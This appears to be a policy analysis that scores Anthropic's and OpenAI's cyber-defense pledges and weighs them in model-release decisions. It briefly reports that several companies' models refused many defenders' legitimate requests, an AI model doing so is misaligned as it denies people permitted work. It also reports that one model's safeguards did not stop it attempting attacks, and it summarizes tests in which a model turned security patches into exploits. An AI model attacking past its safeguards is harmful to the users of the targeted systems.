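In May 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) persuaded 68 software companies to sign its *Secure by Design Pledge*, which has seven goals, such as getting more customers to use multi-factor authentication and reducing default passwords. CISA later put the number of signers at more than 250. Companies promised a good-faith effort toward the goals over the following year and were to publicly document any measurable progress within that year.

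CISA did not grade the companies. Six months into the pledge, Jack Cable, one of the officials leading the effort, said that "maybe 15 or so" concrete reports had appeared, according to The Record's *CISA’s Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress*. By then 248 companies had signed, so about 6% had reported, though all still had time left.

The companies' own accounts of their progress varied. In The Record's *These major software firms took CISA’s secure-by-design pledge*, the login company Okta said it had completed three of the seven goals, while the security company Sophos said it had met the core requirements of all seven. AWS reported that nearly 700,000 customers had started using multi-factor authentication since April 2024, a month before the pledge existed. Its security chief said AWS was already "well aligned" with the pledge when it signed. Some of the reported progress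 would therefore have happened without the pledge.

Cable said that CISA would not remove companies that fell behind. The agency planned a web page linking to progress reports, where readers could see which companies had not reported. It also wanted a civil-society organization to assess progress independently, because it didn't want to be "both the convener and the arbiter".

By late June 2025 the first 68 signers had reached the end of their year. CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* then listed ten companies, fewer than 4% of those that had signed, and stated that the agency did not enforce or verify adherence. The list can't have been complete, because Cable had counted more reports the previous autumn. Okta and Sophos were missing, although both had described their progress to a reporter. The main weakness of CISA's approach is that readers can't tell whether a missing company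 did nothing, published its results elsewhere, or reported them to CISA after the agency had stopped updating the page.

CISA had lost the people who ran the program. Cable left when the Biden administration ended, and Cybersecurity Dive reported in April 2025 that the other two senior advisers, Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, were also leaving. It also reported that software executives had resisted an earlier version of the pledge with firmer commitments. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *CISA’s former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization* that Lord and Zabierek have since started their own organization. Anyone planning a tracker should decide who will run it until the deadlines arrive.

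### What each entry should record

A tracker needs one entry for each promise, so a single announcement may need several. Each entry has seven fields, which someone could fill in for Anthropic's Defender Advantage Fund as follows.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact words | "$35 million in Claude credits"; "We will share details on initial recipients in the coming weeks" |
| Date | 21 August 2026 |
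| Amount | $35 million in usage credits, at list price |
| Deadline | "Coming weeks" for naming recipients; none for awarding the money |
| Beneficiary | Organizations that help open-source maintainers secure their software |
| Source of proof | An announcement by Anthropic or by a recipient |
| Last check | 5 December 2026: two web searches and a news search, no recipient found |

Small differences in how a pledge is worded change what would count as success. In September OpenAI set a target for how much support defenders would use within six months. By 1 November the banner on OpenAI's *Daybreak*, the program's main page, described the company as "offering" $1 billion in credits, while the text below described it as "committing" $1 billion in subsidized access over six months. If defenders had not used all the credits by March, OpenAI would have missed its September target but done everything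 the banner promised.

A tracker should always record whether an amount is cash or credits. The same OpenAI page mentions $17 million in "API credits and direct support" for open-source security but doesn't give the split, so a tracker would have to leave the cash part of that entry blank until OpenAI provides it.

A tracker needs a fixed interpretation of vague deadlines such as "in the coming weeks", and can base it on how long companies took after using that phrase. OpenAI used it about extending its frontline program to partner countries, and made an offer to Ukraine 20 days later. Anthropic's August post used it about expanding the Cyber Verification Program, which took 46 days, and about the fund's recipients, whom Anthropic had not publicly named after 106 days. A 90-day limit would therefore be generous. If a developer gives no deadline, the tracker could treat the pledge as due after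 six months. That limit is arbitrary, but without one the pledge could never be counted as late.

The source of proof is the scorecard field most likely to reveal a promise that nobody can check. In its May update, Anthropic committed to scanning any open-source package it adopts in the future. Outsiders don't know which packages the company adopts, so they can't tell whether it has missed one. To let them check, Anthropic would have to publish a list of the packages and their scan dates, which might help attackers learn what software it runs.

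For some promises, almost every field of a scorecard would be empty. On 27 August 2026 more than 100 organizations, including Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, published an open letter calling for faster work on cyber defense, and more than 200 had soon signed. A CyberScoop commentary, *The Collective Cyber Defense letter wrote your next vendor questionnaire* (2026), pointed out that the letter had no deadlines, sums or measurable targets, so nobody could ever show that it had failed. The letter does ask security companies to measure how many organizations they protect, how quickly they contain attacks and whether fixes work. The commentary advised customers to ask for those figures before renewing a contract. Anyone tracking adherence could ask for them too, but couldn't score them against a promise, because the signers didn't commit to any particular figures.

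### The six verdicts

Each entry gets one of these verdicts:

- Delivered: the beneficiaries got what the developer promised and, in a continuing program, are still getting it.
- Partly delivered: some of it arrived, but the rest did not or outsiders can't confirm it.
- Absorbed: the developer moved the program into another one, where the intended beneficiaries can still get similar help.
- Lapsed: the developer withdrew the offer or stopped making it, and did not replace it at the time.
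- No public evidence: the pledge is due, and a search found no sign that the developer delivered it.
- Not yet due: the deadline has not passed.

No developer on the scorecard receives a verdict of "broken", because outsiders can rarely prove that a company did nothing in private. A developer could receive that verdict if it admitted that it had decided not to deliver.

Two people should score each entry separately, as Wang and colleagues did. Their scorers disagreed on nearly a quarter of yes-or-no questions, and choosing among six verdicts leaves more room for disagreement. The scorers should take no grants or credits from the developers they assess.

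### Hard cases

Almost any sum would satisfy Anthropic's promise of "up to $100M" in credits, but readers will remember the maximum. For a pledge like this, the fairest scorecard would list the maximum and the amount confirmed so far separately, and rate the pledge partly delivered until the developer publishes a total. If Anthropic then reported that partners had used $60 million and that it had turned nobody away, the rating should change to delivered, because Anthropic would have met all the demand.

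When a program is renamed, the tracker should check whether the same people can still get the same kind of help. If they can, it should list the program as absorbed, even if the old web page has disappeared, and record any new conditions. Glasswing needs separate lines for existing members, who kept their access, and new applicants, who face different rules.

Whoever runs the tracker should save a copy of each web page at every check, preferably with an outside archive that records the date independently, because developers edit their pages. When Anthropic announced the merger, it put a dated note at the top of the Glasswing page and left the April text below it, so readers can still compare the two. Other pages change without a note. The first wording of the dashboard survives partly because Alan Coopersmith, a programmer at Oracle, happened to quote Anthropic's text in an email to a public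 mailing list the next day. OpenAI's Daybreak page has no date. At the start of November it gave 65 codebases and 458 accepted patches for Patch the Planet, while Trail of Bits gave 72 and 472 on 5 November. Both are probably right, because the program was growing, but someone who found the OpenAI page a month later might think the two organizations disagreed.

While the details of a flaw are still secret, a tracker can follow the stages in which Anthropic reveals its findings. The company adds the status and severity ratings to its ledger once it has sent the report, and the name of the project when the disclosure period ends. When Anthropic announced Glasswing, it promised that once the flaws it had hashed were fixed, it would reveal their details. It usually waits 45 days after a patch, so the details of a flaw patched on 1 June would have been due on 16 July, and a scorecard should have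 marked them "not yet due" until then.

Totals don't need the same secrecy. Trail of Bits publishes how many issues still lack a patch without naming the flaws, and Glasswing's partners could do the same. Wang and colleagues made a similar argument about protecting model weights. At least one company had publicly described each security measure they looked for, so the other companies could probably have said more without helping thieves.

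The verdict "no public evidence" describes the result of a search, so the entry must list the places searched and the date. CISA's page shows how unreliable a lack of public evidence can be. Before recording the verdict, whoever runs the tracker should write to the developer and any known recipients, and publish their replies. According to Wang and colleagues, when *MIT Technology Review* asked the first seven signers of the White House commitments what they had done, six answered. A reply may still be hard to verify, but it would at least distinguish companies that say they have paid from those that will not say.

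### A scorecard of fourteen pledges

The table applies these rules to what was publicly known on 5 December 2026.

| Pledge | Date | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: free code scanner for maintainers | 20 February 2026 | Lapsed | Anthropic stopped mentioning the free offer when it renamed the scanner |
| Anthropic: Claude for Open Source | February 2026 | Delivered | Maintainers received subscriptions, and applications were still open in November |
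| Anthropic: Mythos Preview for Glasswing's partners | 7 April 2026 | Absorbed | Members moved into the Cyber Verification Program |
| Anthropic: up to $100 million in credits | 7 April 2026 | Partly delivered | Partners received credits, but Anthropic has not given a total |
| Anthropic: $4 million in donations | 7 April 2026 | Delivered | The recipients confirmed the money |
| Anthropic: public report within 90 days | 7 April 2026 | Partly delivered | The May update was on time but gave no total for partners' fixes |
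| Anthropic: recommendations with security organizations | 7 April 2026 | No public evidence | Anthropic has published only brief advice of its own |
| Anthropic: Defender Advantage Fund, $35 million in credits | 21 August 2026 | No public evidence | No recipient is publicly known |
| OpenAI: free scans for open-source projects (Aardvark) | 2025 | Absorbed | Maintainers can apply to run the renamed scanner themselves |
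| OpenAI: Trusted Access for Cyber | 5 February 2026 | Absorbed | OpenAI now runs vetted access through Daybreak |
| OpenAI: $10 million in credits | 5 February 2026 | Partly delivered | OpenAI named four recipients but no amounts |
| OpenAI: Codex for Open Source | By 7 March 2026 | Delivered | Maintainers confirmed that they had received subscriptions |
| OpenAI: Patch the Planet | 22 June 2026 | Delivered | Projects had merged 472 patches by 5 November |
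| OpenAI: $1 billion for frontline defenders | 3 September 2026 | Not yet due | The six months end around 3 March 2027 |

Several of these verdicts are debatable. Anthropic's free scanner is the hardest to judge, because the company may have given some maintainers free access before the offer disappeared, and in October it began offering free scans through OSS Scanner. Those scans came about five months after the renaming, too late to count as a replacement at the time. A developer could also improve several verdicts within a day. For example, Anthropic could move its fund pledge to "partly delivered" just by naming one recipient.

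### Strict and lenient rules

Under a strict rule, a pledge counts as delivered only if someone other than the developer has confirmed all of it. An absorbed program must also give its beneficiaries at least as much as they had before. This rule lowers four verdicts to "partly delivered". The two subscription programs are rated lower because recipients can confirm only their own subscriptions, and no outsider knows how many people were accepted. Patch the Planet is rated lower because two-thirds of its reported issues had no patch, and Aardvark because OpenAI had offered to do the scanning but most projects now have to do it themselves.

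This leaves Anthropic's $4 million as the only pledge delivered. Even that would be in doubt if the rule also required new money, since Anthropic may have announced $2.5 million of it before.

A lenient rule accepts the developer's own statements as evidence and any sum as meeting an "up to" promise. It also accepts a replacement that arrives after a gap, and doesn't count a pledge as late if it has no firm deadline. Under this rule, the $100 million in credits and the 90-day report count as delivered. The recommendations, the Defender Advantage Fund and OpenAI's $10 million count as not yet due, and the free scanner counts as absorbed into OSS Scanner.

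The last row of the next table shows the verdicts as a percentage. Each delivered or absorbed pledge counts as one point and each partly delivered pledge as half a point, and the total is divided by the number of pledges due.

| Verdict | Strict rule | Main rule | Lenient rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Partly delivered | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Absorbed | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Lapsed | 1 | 1 | 0 |
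| No public evidence | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Not yet due | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Score | 50% | 65% | 100% |

The lenient rule is too weak to be useful. It gives a perfect score to companies that have not named any recipients of one fund or disclosed the amount of any award from another. A developer could also guarantee a good result by never setting a deadline. The strict rule rates seven very different records as "partly delivered", so a program that has fixed hundreds of flaws gets the same rating as one that has named four grant recipients.

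The main rule avoids both problems fairly well, but its 65% score is still a poor summary. A scorecard would be more useful if it gave the verdicts with their reasons and left out the percentage, or at least showed the strict and lenient scores beside it.

### Why the companies' scores can mislead

Under the main rule, Anthropic scores 50% on its eight pledges and OpenAI scores 90% on the five of its six pledges that are due. Anthropic lost most of its points on promises that OpenAI did not make, so the scores don't show that OpenAI is much better at keeping promises. Anthropic set a date for a public report, offered to write recommendations and said when it would name the recipients of its fund. OpenAI announced its $10 million in credits without promising to name recipients or report anything.

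If Anthropic had never promised the report or the recommendations, and had given no timing for the fund's recipients, the fund would not be due until February 2027. Anthropic's score would rise to 70%, even though it would have told the public less. A developer that cared only about its score would therefore promise as little as possible. The tracker can reduce this incentive by separately publishing how many of a company's pledges had a fixed amount, a deadline and a means of proof.

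The result also depends on how the tracker divides an announcement into pledges. Five of Anthropic's eight entries come from the Glasswing announcement. OpenAI's Patch the Planet is a single entry, although OpenAI also promised participants subscriptions and credits. If those promises had separate entries, OpenAI would probably score lower, because it has not said how many maintainers received them.

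Weighting the pledges by dollar value would not help. The five with a dollar figure total $1.149 billion, and OpenAI's $1 billion is 87% of that, so the score would mostly reflect one pledge that is not due until March. The weighting would also count a dollar of credits as equal to a dollar of cash.

### What is easiest to verify

Cash donations are the easiest pledges to verify, especially when the recipients are nonprofits that publish accounts. Promised publications are nearly as easy, since anyone can see whether a document appeared on time, though people may disagree about whether it contains enough. Patches to open-source software are harder to verify, because outsiders need the developer or its partner to say which changes belong to the program. Access, credits and fixes to private code are harder still, in that order, because more of the evidence is private.

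Developers report most often on access, then on outcomes, and least often on money, even though access isn't the easiest of the three to check. Eleven of the fourteen pledges offered money or help and are already due. For six of these, the developer has said who received it or how many did. For three, it has reported some result, such as flaws found or patches merged. Four of the eleven had a dollar figure, and only for the $4 million in donations has the developer said how much it handed over.

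The missing money figures would be among the safest to publish, because disclosing how many credits partners have used would not reveal any flaw. Anthropic already has a suitable format in a page on its website that lists its voluntary commitments and describes what it has done about each one. Wang and colleagues praised this page. A similar page for defensive pledges, with the amount awarded, the amount used and the date of the last update, would settle the $100 million entry and resolve much of the uncertainty about the Defender Advantage Fund.

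## What should the record change in a release decision?

A promise to help defenders should carry little weight in a decision to release a model until the help has led to fixes that users have installed. In April 2026, when OpenAI released a model with hacking skills close to those of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic knew of patches for at most 97 of the open-source flaws it had reported. On plausible assumptions, Anthropic's reports had removed only a few percent of attackers' opportunities by November. But delaying a release until more flaws are fixed also keeps the model from defenders. No American law clearly requires a company to report progress on a promise it made in a blog post, although the Federal Trade Commission could demand the figures.

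### What defenders had fixed when similar models arrived

One way to test a head start is to take the date when a similar capability became generally available and check how many flaws had patches by then. Few versions of Anthropic's dashboard survive, so the table uses the count nearest to each release. It compares skill by how often a model completed The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network designed by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Mythos Preview managed it in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

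| Model | General availability in 2026 | Simulated attacks completed | Nearest dashboard count | Known patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 23 April | 3 of 10 | 22 May, 29 days later | 97 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 9 June | Not given | 22 May, 18 days earlier | 97 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | Open weights due by 27 July | 1 of 10 | Early September, about six weeks later | 421 |

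OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) came out 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, though some of Anthropic's partners had started work weeks before the announcement. GPT-5.5 was similar to Mythos Preview, but it completed the simulated attack half as often, and only Mythos Preview completed AISI's other simulation. Like Fable 5, the public version of GPT-5.5 had safeguards that an attacker would have to get around.

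Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had weaker cyber skills but also weaker safeguards. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested it in July. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the safeguards did not stop the model from attempting attacks. However, it never gained full control of a target in 41 tests of exploit writing, while the most capable models did so in 20 on average. The release therefore didn't end defenders' head start, although it gave attackers a tool that can break into small, weakly defended networks.

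Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* If that gap held for Mythos Preview, an open model would have matched it between early August and early November. By 2 November Anthropic knew of 629 patches, so most of the reported flaws were still unpatched at the end of even a seven-month gap. AISI cautions that open models may not repeat the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made.

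Anthropic chose the release date of Fable 5 but had no control over GPT-5.5 or Kimi K3, so its own release date is the right one for judging its decision. The earliest release date from any developer shows how much time defenders had.

The test leaves out repairs that companies made to their own software. Mozilla alone had fixed 271 flaws in Firefox by 22 May. The number of serious CVEs also jumped in June, although Epoch AI, a research group, notes that greater interest in looking for bugs may explain part of the rise. In April, Anthropic had also set a modest goal, that defenders "begin securing the most important systems" before similar models became broadly available. Defenders did begin, but a reviewer deciding on a release needs to know how much of that work they completed.

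### How much protection the fixes provide

Suppose an attacker finds a flaw and uses it against a randomly chosen user. The program has protected that user only if defenders found the same flaw, the project fixed it and the user installed the fix. The share of such attacks that the program prevents is therefore roughly

*P* = *d* × *f* × *u*,

where *d* is the share of attackers' flaws that defenders also found, *f* is the share of those that projects fixed, and *u* is the share of users who installed the fix. The published fix rates are shares of reported flaws, so "found" has to mean found and reported. A flaw in Anthropic's backlog protects nobody.

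In the table, only the fix rates come from published counts. The other percentages are assumptions.

| Fix rate used | Also found by defenders (assumed) | Fixed | Installed (assumed) | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Anthropic reports, 2 November | 50% | 12.4% | 50% | 3.1% |
| Patch the Planet, 5 November | 50% | 23% | 50% | 5.8% |
| Anthropic reports sent by 22 May, upper limit | 50% | 39% | 50% | 9.8% |
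| The same upper limit with favorable assumptions | 90% | 39% | 90% | 32% |

The 90% figure for installation is close to the best case. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) reports that Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's update management service, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of enrolled devices. Many routers and industrial machines will never reach 90%. The 50% figure for overlap may also be generous, since attackers can search software that Anthropic has never scanned.

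In the first row, the fix rate has the most room to grow. If Anthropic scanned until it found and reported every flaw that attackers would find, and maintainers still fixed 12.4% of them, protection would rise to 6.2%. If maintainers instead fixed half of the flaws already reported to them, it would rise to 12.5%. A developer that wants credit for protecting people would therefore do better to pay for repairs than for more scanning.

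Even 32% overstates how much safer a user is, because an attacker needs only one working flaw. If attackers would find three flaws in the same program, and anyone who updates gets all the available fixes together, the chance that a user is protected from all three is 0.9 × (0.9 × 0.39)³, or about 4%, under the favorable assumptions.

### When separate searchers find the same flaws

The value of a fix depends heavily on whether attackers would have found the same flaw. Suppose a piece of software has 1,000 flaws, of which attackers will find ten and defenders will find and fix 100. If both sides search at random, the repairs will on average remove one of the attackers' ten. If both sides find the easiest flaws first, the same repairs could remove all ten.

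There is some evidence that separate searches find the same flaws. Garrity counted 18 flaws that already had a patch when Anthropic reported them. For the PHP flaws, Wiz reported an attack 13 days after Calif did. The duplicates in Anthropic's ledger are weaker evidence, but they suggest that Claude repeatedly finds the same flaws, in which case an attacker with a similar model might find them too.

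Anthropic could measure the overlap directly by having an outside team search some of the same projects with another company's model, without seeing Anthropic's results. If the team confirmed 100 flaws and Anthropic had already reported 60 of them, the overlap for that kind of searcher would be 60%. Anthropic and the team could compare their lists privately.

High overlap increases both the value of each fix and the danger of each unfixed flaw. It may also reduce the credit the developer deserves, because another defender might soon have found the flaw anyway.

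### When a fix shows attackers where to look

Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what a patch changed. Xiao and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, tested how well models can turn that comparison into an attack. They gave Mythos Preview 18 security patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs code from websites. The model wrote working exploits for eight of the flaws in about 12 hours, the first in under an hour. The median fix reached users in a release 19 days after it appeared in Firefox's public code.

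Windows was a harder test because Microsoft doesn't publish the source code. Mythos Preview still produced eight exploits from 21 patches, and each exploit gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Each cost about $2,000 in model use. The researchers estimated that the model would have finished all eight before any device managed by Autopatch received the update.

These tests covered only part of an attack. The Firefox exploits worked only on the browser's JavaScript engine, and real attackers also have to reach their targets and avoid detection. But writing the exploit used to be slow, specialized work. In 2017 the WannaCry attack came 59 days after Microsoft patched the flaw it used.

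A fix can therefore raise the risk for a while. Let *q* be the chance that attackers would have found the flaw without the patch, and *r* the higher chance that they can build an exploit from it. Before the patch, the average risk per user is *q*. Afterwards, only the users who haven't updated are at risk, so the average is (1 − *u*) × *r*. The patch has lowered the average risk once

*u* > 1 − *q*/*r*.

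Mythos Preview exploited 44% of the Firefox patches. If *r* is 44% and *q* is 20%, a patch does more good than harm only once more than 55% of users have updated. If attackers can exploit every patch, that threshold rises to 80%. Greater overlap between searchers raises *q*, which lowers the threshold. The threshold isn't a reason to withhold patches, because the extra risk shrinks as people update, while an unpatched flaw stays open.

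Sometimes users can't update to a fixed version because none has been released. In the podcast episode *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026), Nisimi, a security researcher, describes finding thousands of cases in which a project had fixed a flaw in its main code but not in its latest release. The public record of the change often referred to a security advisory, which made the flaw easy to spot. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) covers a related argument by Anil Madhavapeddy, who wants projects to patch and release faster because AI agents can turn public clues into exploits.

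A developer that releases a stronger model raises *r* for every recently patched flaw, including those its own program helped to fix. With its safeguards off, Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's public model at the time of the tests, exploited two of the Firefox patches and none of the Windows ones. Making Mythos Preview's skills widely available just after a large batch of patches would endanger users who are slow to update more than waiting a month would. A reviewer should therefore ask how many users have installed the fixes as well as how many fixes exist.

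### Ways to weigh a pledge

A reviewer has to put a value on a pledge only if the developer counts it as a benefit or a safeguard. Anthropic and OpenAI didn't do so for most of the pledges they made at launches.

The simplest rule is to give no credit for help that has not been delivered. Under this rule, OpenAI's $1 billion would have counted for nothing on 3 September, and would start to count as defenders used the credits and fixed flaws. The rule is hard to game and encourages developers to start helping before launch. But it is unfair to developers whose help can begin only when the model becomes available, and it treats a signed contract with a water utility the same as a vague target. A reviewer could make an exception for help that the developer is legally bound to provide.

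Discounting a pledge by the developer's past delivery avoids treating every promise as worthless, but the record is too thin to show how large the discount should be. OpenAI scored 90% on the main version of the scorecard, so its $1 billion pledge would count as $900 million. But most of its points came from access and patching programs. A fair discount would compare the credits a company has delivered with the credits it pledged, and neither company has published those figures.

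A stricter approach is to make wider access depend on milestones. Anthropic had already made wider access depend on better safeguards, but it judged for itself when they were good enough. On 2 June it wrote that it had not yet developed those safeguards, and a week later it released Fable 5. Such a milestone would be more credible if an outside evaluator judged whether it had been met.

A milestone based on repairs could take a long time to reach. If Anthropic had to wait until half of the 5,087 flaws it had reported by November were fixed, about 1,915 more patches would be needed. Anthropic's count of patches rose by 208 in the 55 days before 2 November, and at that pace the wait would be about 500 days. Volunteers would in effect decide when the company could release its product, and might be pressured to accept patches they hadn't checked properly. Anthropic could also reach the target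 sooner by reporting fewer flaws or choosing easy ones.

Delaying a release would withhold tools from defenders. Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, while Glasswing had about 200 members. OpenAI's cybersecurity action plan argues against both unrestricted release and limiting these capabilities to a few chosen organizations. Safeguards can also keep defenders from using the tools. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that models from several leading companies were refusing many defenders' requests. A delay by one company also would not stop its rivals from releasing their models.

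These drawbacks are a strong argument against delaying a whole model, but a weaker one against delaying direct access to its most dangerous skills. Defenders can benefit from those skills without direct access, as Anthropic's Enterprise customers do when they scan their code with Mythos 5 through Claude Security.

Milestones would work best if they applied only to direct access and covered things the developer controls, so that a slow maintainer couldn't block a release. Before widening access to Mythos-level hacking capabilities, for example, Anthropic could have to report the confirmed flaws in its backlog, pay for help with the most serious repairs and publish the share fixed within 90 days. It could also wait a set time after major patches so that users could update.

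### Who could require reports

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law doesn't require a developer to report on a grant or patching program promised only in a blog post. But if the developer wrote the promise into its framework, failing to keep it could break the law. A reviewer could give a pledge no credit until it is in the framework.

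SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it, and the ban can apply to a blog post. OpenAI called helping defenders "a central pillar of our safety approach", so a false claim about what it had delivered might violate the ban. A sincere promise that it later failed to keep probably wouldn't, because the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Another obstacle is that the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, but not most hacking that a person directs.

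New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. An unspent grant is not a safety incident, so the Act would probably cover a grant pledge only if the developer included it in its framework.

Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. These audits could be more useful, because an auditor might have access to the billing records that show how many credits defenders used. But an auditor checking a company's safety practices would have little reason to examine a grant program unless the company relied on it as a safeguard.

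The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive commercial claims wherever a company makes them, whether in a safety framework or a blog post. It has to show that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to their decisions. A false promise to renew maintainers' subscriptions might meet that test. A promise of credits for water utilities is a harder case, since few people would buy ChatGPT because of it. Phrases such as "up to" and "targeting" also make it harder to show that a company misled anyone.

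The commission can also order companies to file special reports on their business without accusing them of breaking the law. In January 2024 it used this power to question five companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, about AI investments and partnerships, and its staff published a report a year later. It could use the same power to ask how much each company has awarded in credits and how much defenders have used.
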